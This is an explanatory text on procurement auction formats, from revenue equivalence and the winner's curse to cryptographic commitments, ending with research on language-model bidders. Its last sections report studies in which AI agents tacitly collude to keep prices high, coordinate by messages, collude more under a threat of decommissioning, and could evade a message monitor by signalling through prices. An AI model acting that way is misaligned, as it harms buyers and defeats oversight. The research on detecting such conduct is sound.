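The calculation is easiest if we measure bids and costs down from 100, the highest possible cost. Let *x* = 100 − *c* for a contractor with cost *c*, and *y* = 100 − *b* for its bid *b*. Contractor 1 has *x* = 60. If it wins, it earns *b* − *c*, which equals *x* − *y*.

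Suppose each rival sets its *y* to a fixed fraction *k* of its *x*. A rival's *x* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so contractor 1 underbids that rival with probability *y*/(100*k*). It must underbid both rivals to win, so it wins with probability (*y*/(100*k*))². Its average profit is (*x* − *y*) × (*y*/(100*k*))².

The fraction *k* only scales this profit up or down, so contractor 1 should choose the *y* that makes (*x* − *y*)*y*² as large as possible. The slope of that expression is 2*xy* − 3*y*², which is zero when *y* = 2*x*/3. If the rivals also use two-thirds, nobody can gain by changing. Converting back gives

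*b* = 100 − 2(100 − *c*)/3 = *c* + (100 − *c*)/3.

Each contractor adds a third of the gap between its cost and 100, so contractors with costs of 40, 70 and 85 bid 60, 80 and 90. With *n* contractors, each adds 1/*n* of the gap, so contractor 1 would bid 70 against one rival and 46 against nine. Vickrey gives the equivalent formula for a sale with *N* bidders, where a bidder whose value lies between 0 and 1 offers (*N* − 1)/*N* of that value.

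If contractor 1 bids 60, it wins 36% of the time and earns 20 when it wins, or 7.2 on average. A bid of 50 wins 56% of the time but earns 5.6 on average, and a bid of 70 wins 20% of the time and earns 6.1 on average.

Contractor 1 faces the same problem in the reverse Dutch auction. It must choose a price at which to accept, and the lowest acceptance price wins. While the price is rising, contractor 1 learns only that nobody has accepted yet. If the price reaches 50 without an acceptance, both rivals must have costs above 25. But contractor 1's plan to accept at 60 matters only if nobody accepts earlier, so its calculation already accounted for this. Vickrey calls the two formats "isomorphic", meaning that a bidder has the same options in each, with the same results.

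### Why the average price is the same

The buyer pays 70 under two of the formats and 60 under the other two, but this difference comes from the particular costs in the example. Over many jobs with costs drawn evenly from 0 to 100, the buyer pays 50 on average under all four formats. The second-price and English rules set the price at the second-lowest of three costs, which averages 50. Under the first-price and Dutch rules, the winner charges its own cost plus a third of the gap between that cost and 100. The lowest cost averages 25, so the average price is 25 plus a third of 75, or 50.

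A contractor that follows the first-price formula in effect bids its best estimate of the second-lowest cost. If contractor 1 is the cheapest, both rivals have costs between 40 and 100, and the lower of their costs is 60 on average, so contractor 1 bids 60. Contractor 2's cost is actually 70, so the buyer pays 10 less than under the second-price rule. If contractor 2's cost had been 50, the buyer would have paid 10 more.

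Economists call this result revenue equivalence. Vickrey proved it for the four standard formats, and Roger Myerson extended it in 1981 to any efficient auction in which the bidder with the worst possible value or cost expects to gain nothing. It requires several assumptions:

- Each contractor knows its own cost, and that cost contains no information about the others' costs.
- All costs come from the same distribution, and everyone knows what it is.
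- The contractors care only about average profit, not about risk.
- They bid according to the equilibrium and do not collude.

A contractor that dislikes risk will lower its first-price bid to improve its chance of winning, which makes that format cheaper for the buyer. If everyone knows that contractor 1 usually has low costs, it may bid 65 for a job that would cost it 40 and lose to a rival that bids 62 with a cost of 50, which wastes 10 of the surplus. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, no format is always cheapest when bidders differ in this way, but the English and second-price auctions remain efficient. Laboratory tests in the early 1980s found that revenue equivalence failed with human bidders.

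Even when the average prices match, the price varies more in an English auction than in a Dutch one. Vickrey calculated that with *N* bidders, the variance of the price is 2*N*/(*N* − 1) times as large in the English auction. With three contractors the factor is three, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 for the English auction and 13 for the Dutch. A company with a tight budget may prefer the Dutch auction because its price is steadier.

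The buyer can also announce a reserve price, the most it will pay. In the running case, its best reserve price is 60, half its true ceiling. This raises its average gain from 70 to 71.3, but 6.4% of the time all three contractors cost more than 60 and it gets no deal. Inviting a fourth contractor without a reserve price raises the average gain to 80, so this buyer benefits much more from adding a bidder than from setting the best reserve price.

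### Jobs whose true cost nobody knows

So far each contractor has known its own cost. With a messy data set, the main uncertainty may be how many errors it contains, which affects every contractor in the same way. The contractor that most underestimates the work then tends to submit the lowest bid. Economists call this the winner's curse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Robert Wilson with the first rigorous analysis of it, using the example of companies bidding for oil drilling rights.

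Suppose the job would cost any contractor 70, but each estimates this with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −30 to +30. Individual estimates are right on average, but the lowest of three is on average 15 too low. If each contractor bids its estimate plus a profit margin of 10, the winner loses 5 on average. With nine contractors, the lowest estimate is on average 24 too low and the winner loses 14. A contractor should therefore base its bid on what it would believe about the job if it learned that every rival had made a higher estimate.

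The winner's curse is worse for a contractor that competes against a better-informed rival. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter studied auctions of offshore oil tracts in which some bidders already owned an adjacent tract. As theory predicts, these neighbours made profits on average, while the outsiders roughly broke even overall and lost money on the tracts for which no neighbour bid. A contractor bidding to clean a company's data should be wary if the firm that cleaned it last year doesn't bid.

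An English auction reduces the problem because bidders can see when their rivals leave. If contractor 3 leaves at 85, the others learn that its estimate was high and can raise their own. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction can't learn this way. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that, for this reason, a seller expects at least as much from an English auction as from a second-price one, and at least as much from a second-price auction as from a first-price or Dutch one. The ranking reverses for a buyer, who should expect to pay no more in an English auction than in the others. The result assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and differ only in their information.

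Milgrom and Weber also showed that a seller gains on average by committing to share what it knows about the object. A company that wants its data cleaned could give every contractor the same random sample of records. Contractors with better estimates need a smaller margin against the winner's curse.

### Why a clock is easier than a sealed bid

When contractors know their own costs, the reverse English and second-price auctions give them the same incentives and lead to the same price. But people make fewer mistakes in an English auction run with a clock than in a second-price auction. Li (2017) explains why in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, using a stricter requirement than strategy-proofness.

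A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has such a strategy.

Suppose the clock stands at 65. If contractor 1 leaves now, it earns nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at 40, at worst it earns nothing. If the price has fallen to 39 and it stays, at best it earns nothing, and it may win the job at a loss. Contractor 1 can choose correctly each time without considering what its rivals might do.

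The sealed second-price auction fails Li's test because the best result of a dishonest bid is better than the worst result of the honest one. An honest bid of 40 may lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 50 could win at a price of 100 and earn 60. To see that honesty is still best, contractor 1 has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as in the earlier table. Li's theory describes people who find such comparisons difficult.

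Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four, who bid for money prizes over ten rounds. He measured how far each auction's closing price was from the price that honest bidding would have produced. In the first five rounds, the average error was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with a clock. In the next five, the averages fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since a winner who bid perfectly would have made a profit of about $4. The clock also did better in an unfamiliar variant of the auction, so the students' experience with ordinary auctions probably doesn't explain the result.

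Part of the clock's benefit may come from its display. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which people submitted sealed second-price bids and then watched a rising clock determine the outcome. The display removed about half of the gap in dishonest bidding between the sealed auction and a real clock auction in which bidders saw their rivals leave, although Li's theory predicts no improvement because the rules were still those of a sealed auction. An auctioneer that must use sealed bids can therefore still help human bidders by describing a bid as the price at which they would leave a clock auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tests a similar wording on language models.

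Li notes that obvious strategy-proofness doesn't account for how the rules are worded, and that a bidder may still struggle to find the right strategy in a long game. It also applies only to a single auction. If the same buyer will auction another job next month, contractor 1 may want to hide its low cost now to get a better price later.

### What a dishonest auctioneer can do

Under the second-price rule, the contractors need to trust whoever opens the bids. Suppose the buyer runs the auction and receives bids of 40, 70 and 85. It can tell contractor 1 that the second-lowest bid was 45 and pay 45 instead of 70. Contractor 1 can't detect this from its own messages, since a rival might really have bid 45.

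*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) gives real examples of such practices. Online advertising auctioneers have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot in a second-price auction, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that contractors who distrust the buyer may change their bids or stay away. A contractor that expects the buyer to pay it barely more than its own bid should bid about 60, as it would under the first-price rule, and the second-price auction loses its main advantage.

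Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. They assume the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, so it can lie to one bidder about the others. A lie is undetectable if what each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that an honest auctioneer could have shown that bidder the same thing under some set of rival bids.

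"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" considers auctions that maximise the auctioneer's expected revenue, for bidders whose independent values come from the same distribution, and in which only the winner pays. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three: each bidder acts only once, honest bidding is always best, and the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. Honest bidding is not always best in the first-price auction, the auctioneer can have a reason to cheat in the second-price auction, and the English auction requires bidders to act repeatedly.

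The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows exactly what the auctioneer owes it. The English auction is credible because an auctioneer who pretends that a rival is still competing risks losing the remaining bidder. Suppose contractor 2 leaves a reverse English auction at 50. The buyer can pay 50 and gain 70. If it pretends that contractor 2 is still there and lets the price fall to 45, it could gain 75, but there is a 10% chance that contractor 1 has a cost between 45 and 50 and leaves. The buyer's average gain from pretending is therefore 67.5, so it does better by being honest.

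This result depends on the buyer setting the best reserve price, which is 60 here. In the running case it set none, and contractor 2 left at 70. The buyer could then gain 50 for certain, or 51.4 on average by pretending that a rival was competing until the price reached 60. Pretending would add only 1.4 on average, and the buyer would risk losing the contractor. Under the second-price rule, it could gain 25 more at no risk, because it had already seen the bid of 40.

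Even a first-price auction may not be credible if the auctioneer's own valuation is private, according to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025). This matters in the running case because the contractors don't know that the job is worth 120 to the buyer. In the proof, the auctioneer approaches the bidders one after another and changes the reserve price it quotes to the last bidder.

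Suppose the buyer already has bids of 80 and 90 when it approaches contractor 1. It can claim that it never pays more than 70. Contractor 1 believes that this limit applied to everyone, so it expects stronger competition and bids 57.5 instead of 60. The buyer risks nothing, because a contractor with a cost of 70 or more would not have bid below 80 anyway. Banchio and colleagues show that an English auction can still be credible under these conditions, while a Dutch auction may not be. A buyer using a first-price auction can prevent this trick by publishing its reserve price to all contractors before taking bids.

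### Neutral auctioneers and hashed bids

Vickrey proposed that all bidders deliver their bids to a trustworthy third party, which would certify them and pass them to the seller together. The seller would then show the winner the second-best bid. In the running case, a buyer that sees no bids before closing cannot place a false bid just above 40. The buyer could still enter a fake contractor at 45, but if every real contractor had a cost above 45, the fake would win and nobody would do the work.

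The third party may also cheat. It could tell contractor 1 that the price is 45, charge the buyer 70 and keep the difference. The buyer and the winner can prevent this by comparing what each was told, if the third party lets them communicate. Vickrey also worried about corrupt employees. The person running the auction could conspire with contractor 1 and pay contractor 2 to withdraw its bid, which would raise the price the company pays from 70 to 85.

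Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A hash function turns any text into a short string from which nobody can practically recover the text. Each contractor appends a long random number to its bid and sends the buyer the hash of the result. Without the random number, the buyer could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. When bidding closes, the buyer sends all the hashes to all the contractors. Each contractor then reveals its bid and random number, and anyone can check that they produce the original hash. This prevents the buyer from reading bids early and anyone from changing a bid after the deadline.

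Cryptographers call the hidden bid a commitment, and it must also prevent copying. In some schemes, a buyer that receives a hidden bid can create another exactly 2 higher without knowing either number. Once contractor 1 reveals 40, the buyer can reveal 42 in the name of a fake contractor and pay only 42. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) explains this attack and how digital signatures can prevent it.

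Hidden bids alone don't make a second-price auction credible, because the buyer can submit many fake bids and decide later which to reveal. Suppose it hides fake bids at every multiple of 5 from 5 to 95. After contractor 1 reveals 40, the buyer abandons its eight fake bids of 40 or less and reveals the others. The lowest rival bid now appears to be 45, so the buyer pays 45 instead of 70. The rules can't treat every missing bid as proof of fraud, because an honest contractor may have lost its connection.

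Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who doesn't reveal a bid and paying the fine to the winner. At a fine of 5 per bid, abandoning eight bids costs the buyer 40, more than the 25 it saves. But a more careful buyer could submit a single fake bid of 60. If the cheapest contractor costs less than 60, the buyer reveals the fake bid and may save money. Otherwise it abandons the bid and pays the fine. Before fines, the fake bid saves an average of 3.84 per auction, and the buyer abandons it in only 6.4% of auctions, so the fine must be above 60 to deter it. Honest contractors would then have to risk a deposit about as large as the price of the job.

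With a large enough fine and the best reserve price, the auction needs only two rounds, and the bidders and the auctioneer all do best by being honest. Ferreira and Weinberg prove this for value distributions in which very high values are rare enough, including the even spread in the running case. For some distributions with more extreme values, no fine is large enough. The auction still needs a trusted party to hold the deposits and collect the fines, but that party doesn't need to see the bids early.

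### What each format reveals and how many messages it takes

The formats also differ in how much they reveal about costs, and an auctioneer could use this information in later negotiations. The table counts messages between the invitation and the result, and assumes that all contractors follow the strategies described above.

| Reverse format | What the auctioneer learns | Messages with three contractors |
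|---|---|---|
| English (clock) | Contractor 2's cost is 70 and contractor 3's is 85; contractor 1's is below 70 | 156 in price steps of 1, or 36 in steps of 5 |
| Second-price sealed | All three costs | 3 |
| First-price sealed | Bids of 60, 80 and 90, from which it can work out all three costs | 3 |
| Dutch | Contractor 1's cost is 40; the others' costs are higher | 184 in price steps of 1, or 40 in steps of 5 |
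| Second-price with hashed bids | All three costs, which the other contractors also learn | 12 |

The English auction is best at keeping the winner's cost private, and the Dutch auction is best at keeping the losers' costs private. In the first-price auction, costs stay hidden only to the extent that contractors depart from the formula. Hashed bids keep costs secret until the deadline but then reveal them to everyone, so contractors that expect to meet again may be reluctant to use this method.

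Larger price steps save messages but make the price less exact. The rules must also define what silence means. In a Dutch auction, a contractor whose agent crashes only misses the job. In an English auction, treating silence as a decision to stay could commit a crashed agent to work below cost, so the message count above includes a reply to every price.

A language model that takes several seconds per reply would make a long clock auction slow, but a contractor can instead use ordinary code that stays in the auction while the price is above 40. Online auction sites have long offered such proxy bidders, which bid on a person's behalf up to a stated limit. It is safer for a contractor to run the proxy on its own computer, because a buyer who controls the proxy learns the contractor's cost of 40 and can cheat just as it could in a sealed second-price auction.

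## How language-model agents bid in auctions

The theoretical results for each auction format assume that bidders follow their best strategies. Several research groups have had language-model agents bid against one another to measure how far the agents' bidding departs from theory.

The broadest comparison is *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* by Shah, Zhu and colleagues (current version September 2026), which tested five models in seven kinds of auction. In each auction, three agents running the same model competed to buy an object. Each agent received a value for the object, or an estimate of it, along with an explanation of the rules and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. It then wrote a short plan and a bid.

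The table gives the average distance between the agents' bids and the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The figures for people are reconstructions from summaries of older laboratory experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 0.08 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
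| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5 | No bids | 0.8 | Too few bids | 5.7 | Too few bids |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8 | No bids | 0.5 | 1.3 | Too few bids | Too few bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
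| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

With affiliated values, each bidder's value combines a private amount with an amount shared by all three bidders, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too. With a common value, the object is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that value. Those last two rows use a different scale for people, so they are best compared only with each other. Bidders learn when rivals leave in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

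### The same habit under different payment rules

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made much larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, bid almost exactly in line with theory under both rules. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors under both rules and, unlike people, did worse in second-price auctions.

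In first-price auctions, people and the three middle models mostly bid too high. In second-price auctions, about 92% of the people who don't bid their value bid above it, but most models that missed their value bid below it. Among bids more than 2% away from the true value, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama's and all of Gemini's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors were mostly overbids, like people's.

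*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) offers a likely explanation, based on 21,990 of the short plans that agents wrote before bidding. GPT-4o said it would bid below its value in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans. A typical second-price plan began, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." GPT-4o's bids averaged 82% of value under the first-price rule and 88% under the second-price rule, while the best bids with three bidders are 67% and 100%. The same habit therefore led it to bid too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price auctions.

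A principal can easily test for this by giving its agent the same auction twice and changing only the payment rule. If the bid hardly changes, the agent isn't responding to the rule.

These experiments tested sales, so applying them to the running case assumes that GPT-4o has the same habit in reverse auctions. It would then ask for somewhat more than its cost whatever the payment rule. Contractor 1's best first-price ask is 60, which is a bid of 40 on the scale that measures down from 100. GPT-4o's average error of 27.6% would raise that bid to 51, so the agent would ask for 49. If its rivals follow the formula, its average profit would drop from 7.2 to 5.3.

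Under the second-price rule, an error of 8.7% would raise contractor 1's bid from 40 to about 45. Contractor 1 would lose the job because of this error only if the lowest rival bid fell between 40 and 45, so its average profit would still be about 7.1. Llama's error of 54.9% would raise the bid to 73. If contractor 1's rivals bid honestly, contractor 2 would then get the job, reducing the surplus by 30.

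If all three contractors made GPT-4o's errors, the buyer would pay about 36 on average under the first-price rule and 54 under the second-price rule, instead of the 50 it would pay under either rule without those errors. The buyer could therefore save money by choosing a first-price auction, but only until the contractors switched to a model like GPT-5-mini.

Practice doesn't seem to correct the habit. When Shah and colleagues ran 15 auctions in a row and showed GPT-4o the earlier results, its average first-price error was 25.2% in both the first five auctions and the last five. The exact percentages depend on technical settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. GPT-4o's second-price error ranged from 8.7% to 14.8% at different temperature settings.

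### Clock auctions and the agent that never finished one

Clock auctions help these models as they help people. With affiliated values, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.8% in the open clock auction. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, although each of those results comes from only 46 bids.

Zhu and colleagues found the same with independent private values, which ranged from $0 to $49. GPT-4o bid on average $3.3 below value in a sealed-bid auction and $0.5 below in a clock auction. The gap shrank from $5.3 to $0.3 for Google's openly available Gemma 3 27B, from $0.5 to $0.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from $1.6 to $1.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents couldn't see when rivals left the clock auction, so they improved without learning anything new about the competition. Obvious strategy-proofness predicts this benefit for people.

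GPT-5-mini was the most accurate sealed bidder, and it also stated the right strategy for the clock auction. But it did not complete the clock auction's step-by-step procedure in any run, so Shah and colleagues recorded no clock bids from it. In a real auction, a contractor using this agent might lose the job or, if the rules treat silence as staying in, win it at a loss.

Newer models don't all fail this way. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 left at prices on average $0.49 from its value. The error rose to $2.12 when the instructions came from the affiliated-value version of the auction. An agent may also be able to explain the strategy but unable to carry it out, so a buyer should run a complete rehearsal with each contractor's agent, using the exact messages of the real auction.

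A contractor can avoid the problem by using a proxy bidder, which only needs to know the price at which the model would drop out. The model then has to name a single number again, as in a sealed-bid auction. Shah and colleagues tested a description that could help, telling agents in a second-price auction to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of an ascending clock auction.

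The results were mixed. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and Gemma's from 26.3% to 13.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and the share of its bids within 2% of value dropped from 28% to 7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. The researchers note that Gemini was already close to truthful bidding and had little to gain, but that doesn't explain why its error rose.

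A contractor that already knows its own cost doesn't need a language model to work it out. The model is more useful for estimating an unknown cost by reading the job description and inspecting a sample of the data.

### What first-price results suggest about Dutch auctions

There appears to be no published test of language-model agents in a Dutch auction. First-price auctions provide the nearest evidence, because the two formats give a bidder the same options. If GPT-4o bid in a reverse Dutch auction as it does in first-price auctions, contractor 1 would accept at about 49, when it should wait until 60.

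This inference is weak for two reasons. A Dutch auction requires many replies in a row, so an agent could fail as GPT-5-mini did. Being asked repeatedly whether to accept could also change a model's behaviour, since the same models bid very differently when a second-price auction becomes a series of small decisions.

Dutch and first-price auctions also stop being equivalent when bidders must pay to learn their own values. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) shows that a Dutch auction can then remain efficient where a first-price auction does not, because bidders in a first-price auction all act at once. Suppose each contractor must pay an engineer to inspect the data before it knows its cost. All three might pay in a sealed-bid auction, but in a reverse Dutch auction a contractor that expects a high cost can wait and avoid paying if a rival accepts first.

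A contractor using a language model in a Dutch auction can have the model choose an acceptance price beforehand and have code accept when the auction reaches that price. The evidence from first-price auctions then applies more directly, and the principal can check the chosen price against the formula.

### Losses when nobody knows the true cost

Reasoning ability helped less in common-value auctions. GPT-5-mini's errors were 30.2% under the first-price rule and 14.8% under the second-price rule, even though it had bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it. All five models did worse under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule.

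The winner's curse appeared again when Shah and colleagues measured how the profits of winning GPT-4o agents changed with the number of bidders. Under the first-price rule, winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and the share that made a profit fell from 24% to zero. Under the second-price rule, winners gained an average of $1.30 with four bidders but lost $2.83 with seven.

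If a contractor's agent has this weakness, its principal could use code to correct for the number of rivals, based on how widely the estimates vary.

A very low winning bid is also a risk for the buyer, because a contractor that discovers halfway through that it bid too low may abandon the job or cut corners. A shared data sample and a deposit are therefore especially useful when many language-model agents bid.

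### Wording that improves or spoils a bid

Changing an auction's format is often impractical, so Zhu and colleagues also tested changes to the instructions in sealed second-price auctions. The table gives average errors in dollars across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The average value of the object was $24.50.

| Addition or change to the instructions | Error before | Error after |
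|---|---|---|
| Set out what happens if the agent wins or loses, and explain that its bid doesn't set the price it pays | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Explain only that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Ask the agent to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Ask the agent to think about what its rivals will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
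| Tell the agent to be averse to risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The two additions that explain why honest bidding is safe reduced the average error for all four models. Asking for more reasoning did not reliably help, and thinking about rivals made bids worse because the best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on rivals.

The evidence for the individual effects is moderate. The two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold when the researchers corrected for testing twenty changes. A stricter check that treated each model as a single observation did not confirm the two improvements or the two harmful effects, but with only four models it had little chance of detecting an effect.

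Changes in the agents' bids did not match changes in their written plans. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that the bid doesn't determine the payment, the bids improved, but none of 600 plans repeated the point. Asking agents about the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. A principal should therefore judge an agent by its bids in test auctions. Plans can still warn of a bad bid, because when a plan named an amount, the agent nearly always bid close to it.

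Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tested four stronger ones: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average error under the standard instructions was only $0.03, which left almost no room for the helpful explanations to improve their bids.

These models could still misread unfamiliar instructions. When the researchers described the payment as a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly honest bids to an average error of $8.70. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction but applied it to a second-price one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

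The same mistake would lead contractor 1 to bid 60 instead of 40 in a second-price auction, and to lose to any rival that bid between the two. Flagship models released since the summer of 2026 appear to have no published auction tests, so a principal that uses one of these models should test it on the exact wording of the auction it will enter.

### Fixed and extending deadlines

The closing rule also affects when agents bid. Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of eBay in which three GPT-4o agents competed over ten periods. Each agent could raise its maximum bid, and the platform bid on its behalf only as much as necessary. In the last period, all agents acted at once, so none could respond to a late bid.

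In 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed deadline (63%), the winner last raised its bid in the final scheduled period. That share fell to 2 of 30 (7%) under a rule that extended the auction by one period whenever a bid in the final period produced a new winner. Under this rule, the median winner settled on its final bid about halfway through. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed deadline, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended the bidding.

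Late bids are risky for the buyer as well as the bidder. Suppose contractor 1's agent waits until the last second of a reverse auction and its bid arrives too late. Contractor 2 then wins at a price of 85 under the second-price rule, and the surplus falls from 80 to 50. Extending the deadline whenever a late bid arrives removes much of the reason to wait. The auction still ends after a limited time if each extension requires a bid that beats the current best by a minimum amount.

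### How contractors can raise the price together

Contractors can also collude, or coordinate to keep the price high. Suppose contractors 1 and 2 agree before a second-price auction that contractor 2 will stay out. The remaining bids are 40 and 85, so the buyer pays 85 instead of 70. Contractor 1's profit rises from 30 to 45, and it can give contractor 2 part of the extra 15. The cheapest contractor still does the work, but the buyer's gain falls from 50 to 35.

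Contractor 2 has no reason to break this agreement. It would have to bid below 40 to win, and would then be paid 40 for work that costs it 70. Collusion is harder to sustain under the first-price rule, because contractor 1 must raise its bid to benefit. If contractor 1 bids 80, contractor 2 can break the agreement by bidding 79 and earn 9.

Contractors can also collude tacitly, without any messages. If the same firms meet in many auctions, each may learn that a low bid today leads to low bids from its rivals tomorrow. Tacit collusion is therefore more likely when a buyer auctions similar jobs every week than when it auctions only one.

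Much of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have worked best. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning bidders learned to collude in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. First-price auctions therefore seem more vulnerable to tacit collusion between learning programs, while second-price auctions seem more vulnerable to explicit agreements. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) adds that such bidders collude only under certain conditions, and less when they can see past bids.

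Critics doubted that this would matter in practice. Q-learning programs need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit, so few companies would have reason to use them for pricing. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high.

In the main experiment, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. After each round, each agent saw both prices and the demand for its own product. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, which did not mention collusion or reveal that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Both agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

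To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This suggests that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected a cut to provoke retaliation.

In the August 2026 version of their study, Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning, and that behaviour is similar in first-price auctions. More capable models thus seem to make fewer bidding mistakes without becoming less prone to tacit collusion. Avoiding a price war can be profitable, so an agent that reasons well may be better at avoiding one.

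Studies of other markets have found related behaviour. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market instead of competing. Data-cleaning firms could do the same by each leaving certain customers to a rival. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of tacit collusion among learning programs, which were not language models, that bid to supply electricity, particularly when network limits restricted competition. The paper presents its results as a warning, not as conclusive evidence.

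### Sellers that can message one another

Contractors' agents may also be able to communicate directly, since standards such as A2A let agents find and message one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when sellers can message one another. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an asking price.

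Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, at a price halfway between the matched bid and ask. In the main comparison, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers held ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without.

The average price was $90.52 when sellers could message one another and $87.71 when they couldn't. The margins of error overlap, but the sellers' written reasoning also contained more attempts to coordinate when they could message. Sellers earned less in total with messages, about $451 compared with $613, because they held out for higher prices and made fewer trades. These profits imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Each missed trade wasted $20 of surplus, so missed trades probably caused most of the harm.

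Pressure from the sellers' principals had a larger effect. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission the agent if it did not maintain healthy profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. The researchers describe this as stronger collusion, and the agents' coordination scores were high from the start. But a seller told to protect its margins would also hold out for a better price without colluding.

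The researchers' benchmark has another problem. It treats any price above $90 as above the competitive level, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, everyone would be willing to trade at any price from $80 to $100. A price of $96 may therefore reflect hard bargaining by the sellers or weak bargaining by the buyers. The messages and written reasoning are better evidence of collusion than the price.

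The wider objection is that these markets are artificial. The same few firms meet repeatedly, their costs and the rules stay fixed, and no new competitors enter. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that giving sellers a private channel may itself prompt them to collude. The experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but give little indication of how often this would happen in a real market.

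### What a buyer can do about collusion

Agrawal and colleagues tested a monitor, a separate agent that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers read in their instructions that they could lose their licence to trade. If the monitor gave its highest score, the system limited all the sellers' messages to five characters, still enough to name a price such as "97.50".

Without pressure from the chief executive, monitoring lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24. With that pressure, monitoring lowered it only from $96.26 to $96.16. A buyer usually can't see what rival sellers have told their agents, so it shouldn't rely on a monitor alone. A monitor that reads only messages can also miss sellers that coordinate through their prices.

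Mixing models may not reliably keep prices down either. In the double auctions, the average price was $91.44 when all sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 when the group was mixed. The margins of error overlap, and the mixed group made the highest average profit. Fish and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level when competing firms used different algorithms.

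The wording of a seller's instructions has a clearer effect. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. One included a repeated instruction to focus on long-term profit, and the other included a note that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly.

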